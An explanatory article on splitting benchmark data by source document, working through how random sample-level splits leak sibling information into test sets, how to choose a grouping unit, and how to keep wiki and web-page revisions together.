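# Splitting benchmark data by source document: how it limits train-test leakage and what leakage remains

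## Why samples from one page should not be divided between training and test

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or other items with known answers that researchers use to score and compare machine-learning models. Each item is called a sample. Several samples usually come from the same document, called their source document. For example, an annotator may write five questions about one encyclopedia article, or a team may scan a long report and turn each page into an image for a model to classify.

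Taking several samples from one page saves a lot of labour, but if the benchmark also supplies training data, the samples must be divided between training and test. A sample-level split assigns each sample at random, whatever document it came from, while a document-level split keeps all the samples from one document together. The two can give quite different scores for the same model, and only the document-level split measures performance on documents the model has never seen.

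### What the test partition is for

Most benchmarks of this kind have three partitions that share no samples. Developers fit the model's parameters on the training partition and use the validation partition for choices that fitting leaves open, such as the model's architecture or when to stop training. They use the test partition only at the end, to evaluate the finished model. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) describe these roles in *Model validation in machine learning* and add that data used to decide when to stop training is development data, whatever its label. Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024) point out in *Don't Push the Button!* that many papers call their test set a validation set, so the labels are unreliable.

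What the developers want to know is the model's expected loss on new cases. Write f for the fitted model, (X, Y) for a case and its correct answer from the population in which people will use the model, and L for the loss, which for right-or-wrong questions is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The quantity of interest is

R(f) = E[ L(Y, f(X)) ].

Nobody has the whole population, so developers average the loss over the n test samples instead:

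R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)).

This average is an unbiased estimate of R(f) if each test sample behaves like a fresh draw from the population, given everything that went into fitting f. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes this as the hope behind every use of a held-out test set, but the way the data are split can break this condition. If a test question comes from an article that also supplied training questions, the training data contain information about that question that they would not contain about a question on an unfamiliar article. The average then estimates the loss on new questions about articles already used in training, which is an easier task.

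Baygin and colleagues work mostly with medical data, where the same issue concerns patients. Testing a model on a few seconds of brain recording from a person in its training data is no substitute for testing it on a recording from someone new. They advise deciding first what will be new when people use the model, and choosing the split accordingly. They also warn against trying to fix the problem by repeating a random split many times and averaging the results. The scores agree closely with each other because the shared signal is on both sides of every split, so their agreement doesn't show whether they measure what was intended.

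### What samples from one page have in common

Take an invented encyclopedia article about the Harrow Bridge, from which an annotator writes five questions:

1. Who designed the Harrow Bridge? (Ines Calder)
2. Which river does Ines Calder's bridge of 1911 cross? (the Sele)
3. In what year did the Harrow Bridge open? (1911)
4. What did the Harrow Bridge replace? (a ferry)
5. Which engineer's bridge put the Sele ferry out of business? (Ines Calder)

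Suppose a random split puts the first question in the test set and the other four in training. The fifth question has the same answer as the first and mentions the ferry that the fourth links to the Harrow Bridge. The second pairs Calder's name with the year 1911, and the third links that year to the bridge. A model that has memorized these pairs can name the designer without being able to find answers in a text, which is presumably the skill the benchmark was built to measure. If the benchmark supplies the full article with every question, the overlap is larger, since the model has already trained on the article four times.

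Samples from one page share facts and names, and annotators also reuse an article's wording. Images of sheets from one report share a letterhead, a typeface and a layout, so a classifier can learn to recognise the report. Samples from one page often share a label too. If an article describes a hoax, most of the claims an annotator takes from it will be false, and a model can score well by associating the hoax's name with the answer "false".

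In some benchmarks, samples from one source have the same correct answer. Chakravorty (2026), in *Small Is Enough*, trained small language models to turn AI-edited prose back into one author's own style. Three other models each paraphrased 487 of the author's paragraphs, which gave 1,461 pairs of a paraphrase and the original that the trained model should recover. Each original is therefore the correct output for three pairs. Chakravorty split the data by paragraph, with 414 for training and 73 for evaluation. Splitting by pair would have put the exact text expected for almost every evaluation item in the training data.

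Searching for copied samples misses most of this leakage. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a corpus whose makers built a very large number of rows from a small set of phrases. In one of its splits, no evaluation row appeared word for word in training, and none of the families the makers had sorted the rows into appeared on both sides. Yet all 114,321 evaluation rows were built on phrases that also occurred in training, and the phrase indicated the label. The project's manifest had recorded the overlap since the first commit, but nobody read that field.

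Training and test samples can legitimately share some properties, though, depending on the task. Avram and Ţurcaş (2026), in *CHiPS*, tested ways of identifying which of ten authors wrote a Romanian text. Their 400 files come from 392 works, because a few works are in several parts, and they kept all the parts of a work in one partition. The same authors still appear in both training and test, because the classifier has to learn their styles, but it should not rely on the vocabulary of a particular story.

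### How often a random split separates siblings

Call two samples from the same source document siblings. Suppose a sample-level split sends a share p of all samples to training, and a page has m samples. A test sample from that page has m − 1 siblings, and each of them lands outside the training partition with probability 1 − p. The chance that at least one sibling is in training is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^(m − 1).

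If samples are assigned independently at random in the common 80/20 split, a test sample from a page with two samples has an 80% chance that the other is in training. With five samples per page, the chance that at least one of the other four is in training is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.84%.

| Samples per page | 50/50 split | 80/20 split | 90/10 split | Document-level split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
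| 2 | 50% | 80% | 90% | 0% |
| 3 | 75% | 96% | 99% | 0% |
| 5 | 93.8% | 99.8% | 99.99% | 0% |
| 10 | 99.8% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 0% |

In a benchmark of 1,000 pages with five questions each, an 80/20 sample-level split puts about 1,000 questions in the test set. On average, fewer than two of them come from a page with no questions in training. The typical test question has three others from its page in the training set. A larger training share, which developers usually welcome, increases this overlap.

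The number of samples per page varies in real benchmarks, so the average can mislead. If 1,000 pages have one question each and another 200 have five, the average is below two per page, but half of all the questions come from the pages with five. About half of the test questions therefore have another question from the same page in training. It is more accurate to compute this share for each page and then average over samples.

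A document-level split makes the figure zero by construction, provided that the grouping identifier correctly identifies the document, which takes some care when a page has several revisions.

These percentages count the exposed test samples. They do not measure how much the score will rise, which depends on whether the model can use what sibling samples share. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that predict whether a language model's answer is wrong, using ScientistQA, a benchmark with several questions about each person. An ordinary 80/20 split by question put the same people in both training and test, although no question appeared twice. Compared with keeping each person's questions together, this split raised one detector's score a great deal and another's only slightly. The detector that gained most was a small classifier that reads the language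 model's internal states and can pick up regularities peculiar to a person. A sample-level split can therefore change the ranking of methods as well as their scores.

Siblings have a second effect, which a document-level split does not remove. Test samples from one page remain siblings of each other, so they carry less evidence than their number suggests. Baygin and colleagues give the usual approximation for the effective sample size,

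N_eff ≈ N / (1 + (m̄ − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of samples, m̄ the average number per group and ρ the correlation within a group. Their example has 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people with ρ = 0.6, which is worth about 48 independent observations. The same sum applies to 600 questions about 30 articles. The score is then unbiased but noisy, and an error bar computed from 600 will be far too narrow.

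### Leakage and contamination

Leakage is overlap between a benchmark's training and test partitions that raises the test score without reflecting the ability being measured. Contamination is a model's exposure to test material, or to the documents behind it, by some other route. That route is usually pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns from an enormous collection of text, but it can also be a web search during the test. Benchmark makers can fix leakage by dividing their data differently, but no division changes what a model has already learned from. A language model pretrained on the article about the Harrow Bridge can name the bridge's designer under either split.

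Published usage is looser than this. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) defines leakage as any feature of an evaluation that gives a model information it should not have, and contamination as the special case in which the benchmark itself is in the training material. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) uses "domain-level contamination" for training a model on one random part of a benchmark and testing it on another, which most people would call using the training partition. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses "benchleaking" for test examples that enter a language model's training data. A claim that a benchmark is "free of leakage" therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of overlap its creators checked for.

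Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered reviews from 17 scientific fields that had found leakage in 294 papers, and sorted the causes into eight types under three headings: poor separation of training and test data, features the model should not have, and a test set that does not come from the distribution the scientific claim is about. Dividing samples from one page between training and test falls under the third heading, as "nonindependence between training and test samples", because the test set then represents familiar pages while the claim is about unfamiliar ones. It does not fall under the first heading, where duplicates belong, because a sample-level split still puts each sample in only one partition. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a study that predicted gene mutations from tissue images and had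 the same patients in training and test, though its claim was about new patients.

Whether such a split is wrong therefore depends on the claim the score is meant to support. Kapoor and Narayanan make an exception where the claim concerns data with the same dependence structure. For instance, a company that wants a model to answer questions about one fixed manual can reasonably divide the questions at random. Few benchmarks are limited to such a narrow claim, and people cite their scores as measures of reading or fact-checking in general.

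Apicella and colleagues classify leakage by whether it enters when the dataset is made, preprocessed or split. Dividing samples from one page between training and test causes leakage at the split. They distinguish two kinds of leakage at this stage. In similarity leakage, the partitions hold the same or overlapping data, and in distribution leakage, the split ignores the different sources from which the data came. Dividing five questions about one article involves both kinds if each question includes the article's full text, but mainly distribution leakage if the questions appear without it. In one of their scenarios, a classifier sorts short excerpts into legal, technical and marketing text. When excerpts from one document are on both sides, the classifier learns to recognise the document, so its score is poor evidence of how well it distinguishes the categories. This problem remains even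 though the task legitimately allows the model to see all the unlabelled excerpts in advance.

Apicella and colleagues consider distribution leakage easy to avoid with a proper split, but Kapoor and Narayanan call nonindependence a hard problem in general, because researchers often do not know how their data depend on one another. For questions written from one page, leakage does seem easy to avoid, since the annotator knew which page was open and only had to record it. It is not easy to avoid when nobody recorded the link between two samples.

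### An early benchmark that kept its sources apart

Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, which Andrew Maas and five colleagues introduced in 2011, contains 25,000 training and 25,000 test reviews from IMDb for classifiers that label a review positive or negative. According to its README, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, no film has more than 30 reviews in the collection, because reviews of the same film tend to have correlated ratings. The README also states that no film appears in both the training and test sets, so a model gains nothing significant by memorising terms unique to a film and their associated labels. If reviews had been split at random, a film with 30 reviews would have had about 15 in each set, and a model could have predicted the test labels fairly well from the name of the film's lead character.

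Each review is its own document, so splitting by document would have left the same films in both training and test. The makers split by film instead. Their release has no labelled validation set, so anyone who makes one from the training reviews faces the same choice between splitting by review and by film. The release includes a URL for each review that leads to the film's page, which is enough to keep the films separate.

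## Choosing what to group by

A benchmark's grouping unit is whatever its makers keep whole when they split the data, and it determines what the test score estimates. The film-review dataset is split by film, so its score estimates performance on reviews of new films. Splitting by review would have estimated performance on new reviews of films already in the training data.

### The possible units, from fine to coarse

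The table lists the usual units, with a benchmark of questions about companies' annual reports as the example.

| Unit kept whole | In a set of annual reports | What the test score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | One question | Accuracy on new questions about passages used in training |
| Paragraph | One passage and all its questions | Accuracy on new passages of reports used in training |
| Page | One sheet, with its tables and layout | Accuracy on new pages of reports used in training |
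| Whole document | One company's report for one year | Accuracy on new reports, often from companies used in training |
| Template or publisher | All reports in one design or from one company | Accuracy on unfamiliar designs or companies |
| Site or repository | All reports from one online archive | Accuracy on an archive the model has never met |
| Time period | All reports for one year | Accuracy on later reports, many from familiar companies |

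Grouping by a small unit is sometimes correct. Chakravorty's style models will only be used on new paragraphs by the same author, so grouping by paragraph was sensible.

Most of these units nest. A page belongs to one document and a document usually has one publisher, so a split by publisher also keeps documents and pages whole. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, similarly notes that in financial records, pages of one document, statements of one account and invoices from one supplier may not be independent observations. Time periods do not nest this way, because a company that reports every year will be on both sides of a split by year.

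### Random pages against whole documents

Pfitzmann, Auer and colleagues (2022), in *DocLayNet*, measured the effect of splitting a dataset of long documents by page. Their dataset has 80,863 PDF pages, mostly from technical documents of more than ten pages, such as manuals and financial reports. Annotators drew a box around each element of a page and gave it one of 11 labels, such as text, table, caption or page footer. A detector is a model that predicts these labelled boxes from the page image.

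The score is mean average precision, or mAP. It starts from the overlap between a predicted box P and a true box T, known as intersection over union:

IoU = area(P ∩ T) / area(P ∪ T).

A predicted box is correct if its label is right and its IoU reaches a threshold. The detector also attaches a confidence to each box. Going down the list from the most confident box, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of all true boxes found so far. Average precision (AP) is the average of precision over all levels of recall. It is high when the correct boxes come first and few are missing. With K labels, mAP averages AP over the labels and over ten thresholds t from 0.50 to 0.95:

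mAP = (1 / 10K) Σₖ Σₜ AP(k, t).

Passing the strict thresholds requires exact placement, especially for thin elements. If a true footer box is 100 units wide and 10 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 2 units too low, the overlap is 800 and the union is 1,200. The IoU is then 0.67, which passes four of the ten thresholds. The same error on a paragraph 50 units high gives an IoU of 0.92, which passes nine.

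Pfitzmann and colleagues trained the same Mask R-CNN detector on two versions of the data, one that kept whole documents together and one that assigned pages at random.

| Label | Whole documents held out | Random pages held out |
|---|---|---|
| Page footer | 62 | 89 |
| Page header | 72 | 90 |
| Caption | 68 | 83 |
| Table | 82 | 89 |
| Text | 85 | 91 |
| Title | 77 | 81 |
| All 11 labels | 72 | 84 |

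The gap is 12 points with all 11 labels and 9 points (78 against 87) with a reduced set of five. Five training runs on the whole dataset gave an error bar of about 1%, so random variation between runs does not explain the gap. The pattern across labels is consistent with the detector having learned the look of particular documents. Headers and footers, which recur in the same place across pages, gained 18 and 27 points, while titles, which usually appear once per document, gained 4.

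Whether the data is split by page or by document also changes how the detector compares with people. When several annotators labelled the same pages, their boxes agreed with an mAP of 82–83. The detector would seem to match this human consistency if pages were split at random, but it scores about ten points lower when whole documents are held out.

Later layout research has mostly adopted DocLayNet's fixed partitions. For example, *Advanced Layout Analysis Models for Docling* (2025) scores newer models on DocLayNet's test set. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between splitting by page and splitting by document with a newer detector, so the 12-point gap describes one model of that period. Some work still splits by random page. *GutenOCR* (2026), which presents a model that reads text from page images, draws about 10,500 evaluation pages uniformly at random from three collections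 and uses all the remaining pages for training or validation. Reading text probably depends less on a document's design than drawing boxes does, but measuring how much training on other pages of the same documents helped would require a second score with whole documents held out.

### Journals and templates

Zhong, Tang and Jimeno Yepes (2019) state in *PubLayNet* that they partitioned their pages by journal, to test models on unseen paper templates. Each article appears in one journal, so no article can have pages in two partitions. This grouping is coarser than DocLayNet's, which is by document. Pfitzmann and colleagues are therefore wrong about PubLayNet when they write that, to the best of their knowledge, the makers of PubLayNet and DocBank had not considered splitting on document boundaries.

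The validation and test pages came from journals with at most 2,000 pages and at least 320 figures, 140 tables and 20 lists. A random half of these journals supplied the validation pages, and the other half supplied the test pages. All other journals went to training, with a cap on pages from each. The 2,000-page limit prevented one large journal from dominating the test set.

The split may not test unseen templates. Pfitzmann and colleagues point out that publishers typeset scientific articles in uniform templates, and two journals from one publisher may well share a design. In their tests, a detector trained on PubLayNet scored 93 on PubLayNet's test pages and 30 on DocLayNet's, counting only labels that both datasets have. Some of that drop comes from different labelling conventions, and much of the rest is probably because PubLayNet has only biomedical articles. Its split supports claims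 about new biomedical journals, but no regrouping of the same pages could support claims about manuals or tenders.

Business forms show the effect of templates more directly, because one template can produce hundreds of documents. *VRDU* (2022) is a benchmark for extracting fields such as names, dates and prices from forms. It scores models by F1, which combines the precision and recall of the extracted fields. The same templates occur in training and test in its mixed setting, but its unseen setting tests models on templates that were not in training. One of its two datasets has 1,915 registration forms in three templates, so in the unseen setting a model trains on two templates and is tested on the third.

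With 200 training documents, LayoutLMv2 scored 89.2 on the registration forms with mixed templates and 72.0 with unseen ones. LayoutLMv3 dropped from 89.8 to 62.6, so which model scored higher depended on the split. On the other dataset, 641 invoices and receipts for political advertising, LayoutLMv2 scored about the same with mixed templates (46.5) as with unseen ones (46.3). Those documents come in many templates with few examples of each, so even the mixed setting probably tests a model largely on templates it has rarely seen. Grouping by template matters most when a few templates account for many documents.

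### Publishers and news sites

Many datasets for detecting false news label an article by the reputation of the site that published it. A model can then score well either by using the article's content or by recognising the site.

*Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (2021) tested whether models that classify news as reliable or unreliable were recognising the site an article came from. When the researchers assigned whole sites to training, validation and test, every model was significantly less accurate than with a random split of articles. They then returned to the random split and gave each site a random label. These labels have nothing to do with reliability, so a model can only predict them by recognising the site. The strongest model, which read each article's title and text, scored only about 2% lower than with the true labels.

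Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a popular corpus of 21,417 genuine and 23,481 fake articles, on which simple classifiers often score above 98%. Verma removed duplicates and the news agency's name, then compared a random split with one that kept topics apart. F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.81. Most of that fall occurred because the share of fake articles differed between the two sides of the topic split, so the classifier's cut-off for calling an article fake no longer suited the test set. After Verma resampled the test articles to the original proportions, F1 was 0.94. Average precision, which does not depend on a cut-off, fell by 5.2 points. Anyone who compares two grouping units this way should check that the mix of labels stayed the same.

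No split of this corpus can show whether a model recognises falsehood, because all the genuine articles come from one newswire. Holding out that newswire would leave no genuine articles in the training set. When Verma tested the trained models on a separate collection of fact-checked claims, they ranked false claims above true ones only slightly better than chance.

Splitting by time does not help much either when the publishers stay the same. Verma found that training on earlier articles and testing on later ones barely reduced performance. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, split a larger news collection in six ways, including by time, event, topic and publisher. Their baseline model struggled particularly with unfamiliar classes of publisher, while articles from the same publisher varied less from year to year than they had expected.

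### Units that cut across each other

Splitting program code by file, with each file as a document and its lines as samples, can put lines from the same commit in both the training and test sets. A commit is a set of changes that a developer saves together, and it often touches several files.

In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) followed 32.5 million lines through the histories of 120 software projects and trained models to predict which would disappear soonest. He measured concordance, the share of pairs of lines that a model puts in the right order of survival, which is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. An early version of the model, trained and tested on a split by file, scored so high that Gurov did not believe the result. He then kept the model and the lines fixed and changed only how he separated training from test.

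| How Gurov separated the lines | Concordance for removal |
|---|---|
| By file | 0.83 |
| By commit | about 0.75 |
| By directory | about 0.75 |
| Training on the past, testing on the next six months | 0.72 |
| By repository | lowest of all |

Measured from the chance level of 0.5, the model's concordance was a third lower on later lines than under the file split. The file split inflated the score because training and test lines shared outcomes. The features did not leak information from the future, since every input was known when the line was written. Gurov first suspected lines deleted in the same event, but keeping each such event on one side of the split lowered concordance only to 0.77. The main cause was that a split by file puts lines added by one commit on both sides, and those lines share much of their context and outcomes.

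The size of the effect depended on what the model had to predict. When it predicted removal by small local edits, rather than removal in bulk or along with a whole file, its score was only about 0.06 lower on the test on later lines than on the file split.

For a tool that flags fragile code, Gurov recommends testing on later lines within each project, because such a tool would normally have the project's history to learn from. He does not recommend splitting by repository, which gave the lowest scores, because it measures how well a model transfers to projects it has never seen. He also recommends repeating the test at several dates, because concordance for removal ranged from 0.55 to 0.72 across his five dates, depending on which projects were deleting code at the time.

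### When repetition is part of the task

Companies and public agencies sort their purchases into standard categories and buy the same things repeatedly. In *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, Gupta (2026) assembled 1.26 million labelled purchase lines from the states of California and Washington and split them in four ways. The first split assigned lines at random. The second kept together all lines with the same item description, ignoring case and punctuation. The third tested on later periods, and the fourth on suppliers absent from training.

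Under the random split, about 61% of test rows in each state had a description that also occurred in training. Every model that learned from word counts scored higher under the random split than under the grouped split, by 0.8 to 8.6 points. The table gives percent accuracy at the finest level of the category system. Naive Bayes is a simple classifier based on word frequencies, nearest neighbour copies the label of the most similar training row, and DistilBERT is a small neural language model.

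| State and model | Random rows | Grouped by description | Later period | New suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, naive Bayes | 45.9 | 40.8 | 41.0 | 33.7 |
| California, nearest neighbour | 43.0 | 34.5 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| California, DistilBERT | 43.8 | 40.4 | 40.4 | 32.6 |
| Washington, naive Bayes | 78.9 | 76.4 | 78.5 | 77.8 |
| Washington, nearest neighbour | 87.5 | 79.5 | 81.3 | 83.5 |
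| Washington, DistilBERT | 87.1 | 83.0 | 84.9 | 85.8 |

Nearest neighbour gains most from the random split because it returns the label of the repeated item. In Washington, this gain made it score as well as DistilBERT, which was ahead by 2.3 to 3.6 points under the other three splits.

The supplier split is the hardest in California, but in Washington it gives higher scores than grouping by description. Gupta left repeated descriptions in the period and supplier splits because buyers reorder items and different sellers offer the same product. As a result, about 42% of the Washington test rows from new suppliers had a description that also occurred in training. For test rows from later periods, the figure was 27% in Washington and 52% in California. A supplier is a coarser unit than an item, but one item can have several suppliers, so holding out suppliers did not hold out items.

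The relevant column depends on how people use the classifier. A company that keeps buying from its usual suppliers will see many repeated items, and the later-period score includes them at a realistic rate. The supplier score suits a new customer with unfamiliar suppliers. Grouping by description measures only how well the model classifies items that no one has classified before.

Gupta's own product, for example, looks up items that the customer has already coded and passes only the remainder to a model. Over one month, human reviewers accepted 32.4% of the model's 1,084 suggestions. On the benchmark's random split, naive Bayes was 31.9% accurate on the California test rows with new descriptions. The 40.8% from the grouped split would have overestimated the acceptance rate, probably because that test set also contains common items, while the product's model receives mostly rare ones. The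 close match is suggestive at best, because the reviewers worked for three pilot customers with different category systems and Gupta founded the company that sells the product.

### What a coarse unit costs

Grouping by a coarser unit leaves fewer groups. In *FormStruct-Bench*, Ban, Zhu and colleagues (2027) built a benchmark of 7,000 form images by filling each of 70 blank templates in 100 ways. They assigned 49 templates to training, 10 to validation and 11 to testing. This keeps the test layouts out of the training data, but the 1,100 test images come from only 11 designs.

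If we assume, for illustration, a moderate correlation of 0.3 between results on forms from the same template, the 1,100 images have an effective sample size of 1,100 / (1 + 99 × 0.3), or about 36. Generating more images from the same 11 templates would barely increase it.

With so few groups, the test set also differs unintentionally from the training set. Government and immigration forms are 27% of the training templates and business forms are 16%, but the test set has neither. Finance, banking and utilities makes up 12% of the training templates but 36% of the test templates. Moving one template in or out of the test set changes a field's share by 9 percentage points. The training templates have one to eight regions per page, but the test templates have only four to six, so the results are weak evidence of performance on very simple or very complicated forms. Ban and colleagues accept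 these limits and advise reading the results as performance on the fields represented. Assigning templates more carefully can improve the balance somewhat, but the small number of templates still limits it.

### The dispute over patients and records

Medical researchers debated the same choice in 2017, with patients in place of documents. They often use cross-validation, where they split the data into parts, test on each part after training on the others, and average the results. Record-wise cross-validation assigns measurements to parts at random, so one person's measurements can be in several parts. Subject-wise cross-validation keeps all of a person's measurements in the same part.

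Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) argued in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* that only splitting by subject suits a diagnostic tool for new patients. In their example, two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed does not separate the groups, so a model should do no better than chance on a new person. But if each person has ten records and the records are split randomly, the model can learn that anyone walking at exactly 0.4 is healthy, and it scores 100%.

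They then tested both methods on smartphone sensor data from 30 people performing six activities. The subject-wise error was 27% with data from two people and fell to about 7% when nearly all 30 were available for training. The record-wise error was about 2% however many people they used.

Real data do not reveal which estimate is right, so Saeb and colleagues also simulated patients. Each simulated value was

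y = aβ + bu + cv + dε,

where β is +1 for a patient and −1 for a healthy person, u is a random feature of the person that stays the same across records, v varies from record to record, and ε is a noise term common to the whole population. The constants a, b, c and d set the strength of each part. The true error came from testing the trained models on ten further simulated people. The subject-wise estimate was close to it, and the record-wise estimate was far too low. The gap narrowed as the number of people rose from 4 to 32, because individuals became harder to recognise.

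They also reviewed 62 published studies that predicted clinical outcomes from phones or wearable sensors. The 28 that split data by record had a median error of 5.6%, compared with 13.0% for those that split by subject. The studies also differ in other ways, so the splitting method may not account for the whole gap.

One of the paper's reviewers, Max Little, objected in Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*. He proposed treating every record as an independent draw from a mixture of people. Under this assumption, records from one person resemble each other but are still independent and come from the same overall distribution, so a random split is valid. Splitting by person would give the training and test data different distributions, and the model would underfit because its training data lacks part of the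 pattern it needs. In speech recordings from people with Parkinson's disease, he showed a feature whose distribution differed between each held-out person and the rest, while successive records from one person were almost uncorrelated. He added that estimates from a handful of people vary widely, and that splitting by person leaves other confounds in place. For example, if all the healthy volunteers are younger than the patients, a model can diagnose by age under either method.

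Little's mathematics is sound, but it assumes that future records come from the same pool of people as the training records. That is the wrong assumption for a tool that diagnoses strangers. The other reviewer, Gaël Varoquaux, made the distinction explicit in his part of the exchange. In the notation for expected loss, with Z for the person a record comes from, there are two different quantities:

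R_known(f) = E[ L(Y, f(X)) | Z is in the training data ]

R_new(f) = E[ L(Y, f(X)) | Z is not in the training data ]

A random split estimates how well a model works on people in its training data, and a split by person estimates how well it works on new people, so the choice depends on the intended use. Saeb and colleagues accepted that a tool which follows a known patient needs that patient's earlier data. They noted that a random split is wrong even then, because it also trains the model on the patient's future data, and they recommended splitting by time.

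Little's point about underfitting has some merit when there are few groups. In the sensor data, the subject-wise error depended strongly on how many people were available for training. Developers usually train the version they release on everyone, so a test that held out half of a small set of subjects would understate that version's performance. *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation* (2021), a study of 24 minipigs with three samples each, uses both methods and treats the record-wise score as too high and the subject-wise score as too low. That gives a useful range, but the true score for new subjects is probably nearer the subject-wise score, as it was in the simulation.

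Studies still differ in how they split data. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data* (2026) reviews studies that predict the mental health of pregnant women and new mothers from phones and wearable sensors. Two teams pooled all participants' days and split them at random, one left out a whole participant at a time, and one did not report how it split the data. Another built a separate model for each woman, so her own earlier records were legitimate training data.

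### A rule for choosing

The grouping unit should be the coarsest thing that will be new every time someone uses the model. If users will bring new articles from publishers that the training data cover, the unit is the article. If they will bring forms in designs that nobody has collected yet, it is the template. If they will apply the model to next year's documents from the same sources, the split should be by date, with those sources in both the training and test sets to match that use.

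Benchmark makers often cannot predict how a benchmark will be used. In that case, they should at least keep all examples from the same document in the same split. If one template or publisher accounts for many documents, or if the publisher largely determines the label, they should group by template or publisher instead. When uses differ, two test sets, one from sources seen in training and one from new sources, are more informative than a single compromise.

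The choice of unit should take into account any other ways the samples arrived together, as Gurov's lines did in commits. If a second unit cuts across the first, keeping one whole can still split the other, so the grouping may need to include both. Copies of one document under different names also need to be grouped together.

The choice also depends on how many groups would be in the test set. With only ten or so, the score will depend heavily on which groups were chosen. It may be better to use the next finer unit and claim less. For example, a report could give accuracy on new forms in known templates, and separately give the result on unseen templates with its wide margin of error. If there is time for only one extra experiment, a useful one is to train the same model under a finer and a coarser unit, with the same mix of labels in both test sets. If the scores agree, the finer unit is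 adequate for that model and task. If they differ, it is best to publish both, each labeled with its unit.

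## Keeping every revision of a page together

A document-level split needs an identifier shared by every sample from one document. This identifier is easy to get wrong when documents change, as Wikipedia articles, news stories and most other web pages do after publication. Many collections store each saved version, or revision, as a separate record. A benchmark maker who treats each record as a document will spread nearly identical texts across the partitions, and may still call the result a document-level split in good faith.

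### How wikis, news sites and crawls store versions

MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, keeps the old versions of an article when someone edits it. *tables.sql* (Wikimedia Phabricator, 2014), a script that creates the software's database, defines one table of pages and another of revisions. Each page has one row, which holds its number, its title and the number of its latest revision. Each edit adds a row to the revision table with a new revision number, a timestamp, the page's number and a pointer to the stored text. Correcting one comma therefore produces a second complete text of the article. When an editor undoes a change, the new row can point to the old text, so two revisions with different numbers may have identical text.

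In *WPTokens*, Joubert (2026) counted 153.6 million revisions of 2.75 million articles in the history of French Wikipedia up to April 2026, an average of 56 per article.

News sites usually keep a story at one address and replace the text when they update it, so older versions survive only in archives. A web crawl, in which a program follows links and downloads the pages it finds, stores a new copy of a page, called a capture, on each visit, even if the page has not changed. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) combined 26 crawls of German academic websites from 2012 to 2025. The 1.88 billion captured pages gave 786 million usable texts, of which only 111 million were distinct.

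Removing duplicates in this way leaves the revisions in place. Idahl and colleagues found duplicates with a hash, a short code computed from the exact text. Changing one character produces a different hash, so a staff page counts as two distinct texts if its phone number is updated. The researchers also kept links between different texts from the same address, which a benchmark maker could use to group the versions of each page.

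### How many pages a random split divides

Suppose every page has m revisions and a random split sends each revision to training with probability p. All of a page's revisions land in training with probability pᵐ, and all land in the test set with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance that the split divides the page is therefore

1 − pᵐ − (1 − p)ᵐ.

Suppose every page has five revisions and an 80/20 split assigns each revision independently at random. About 33% of pages (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵ = 0.328) will have all their revisions on one side of the split, and the other 67% will have revisions in both the training and test sets.

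| Revisions per page | Entirely in training | Entirely in test | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 5 | 32.8% | 0.03% | 67.2% |
| 10 | 10.7% | under 0.001% | 89.3% |
| 20 | 1.2% | under 0.001% | 98.8% |
| 56 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | over 99.99% |

Nearly all of the 33% of pages whose revisions stay together are in training. Out of 10,000 pages with five revisions each, about 3,277 would be entirely in training, 6,720 would be on both sides and three would be entirely in the test set. The test set would hold revisions of about 6,723 pages, and only three of those pages would have no revisions in training.

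Two revisions of the Harrow Bridge article may differ by one word, so they also have more in common than the sibling questions discussed earlier, which share a few names and dates. If one revision is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the model is tested on nearly the same text it was trained on.

### Which identifier to group by

A revision ID can't serve as a group key because each revision has its own. The other candidates are the page's title, its URL and its page ID, which is the number MediaWiki gives each page. Each of these fails when editors make certain changes to an article.

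| Group key | After a rename | After deletion and re-creation | After editors merge or divide articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision ID | Separates every revision | Separates every revision | Separates every revision |
| Title | Separates samples collected before and after | Keeps the old and new pages together, even if the subject changed | Separates articles that share text |
| URL | Same as title on a wiki | Same as title on a wiki | Separates articles that share text |
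| Page ID | Keeps all revisions together | Usually separates the old page from the new one | Separates articles that share text |

MediaWiki stores the title with the page and not with each revision, so in a single copy of the database, all revisions of a page come under its current title and grouping them by title causes little trouble. But when a benchmark combines data from different dates, an article renamed in between has different titles in its earlier and later samples. A rename usually leaves a redirect at the old title, but editors can later put another article there. Developers on Wikimedia Phabricator note that one title can correspond to several page IDs over time, after deletions, restorations or renames.

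The same title can also be written in different ways. MediaWiki replaces spaces with underscores when it stores titles, and Wikimedia Phabricator's *MediaWiki content history dataset issues* lists inconsistent title formatting and duplicate rows for the same revision among the known faults of a Wikimedia dataset. Anyone who groups revisions by title has to convert all titles to one format first.

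The usual URL of a wiki page contains its title, so it has the same weaknesses. Redirects add another weakness, because a crawler that visits the old address receives the article under that address. On news sites, one article can have many addresses that differ only in a tracking code or in "http" versus "https". In *NEWSROOM*, Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018) accounted for differences in protocol, port, query parameters and fragment (the part after a "#") before comparing addresses.

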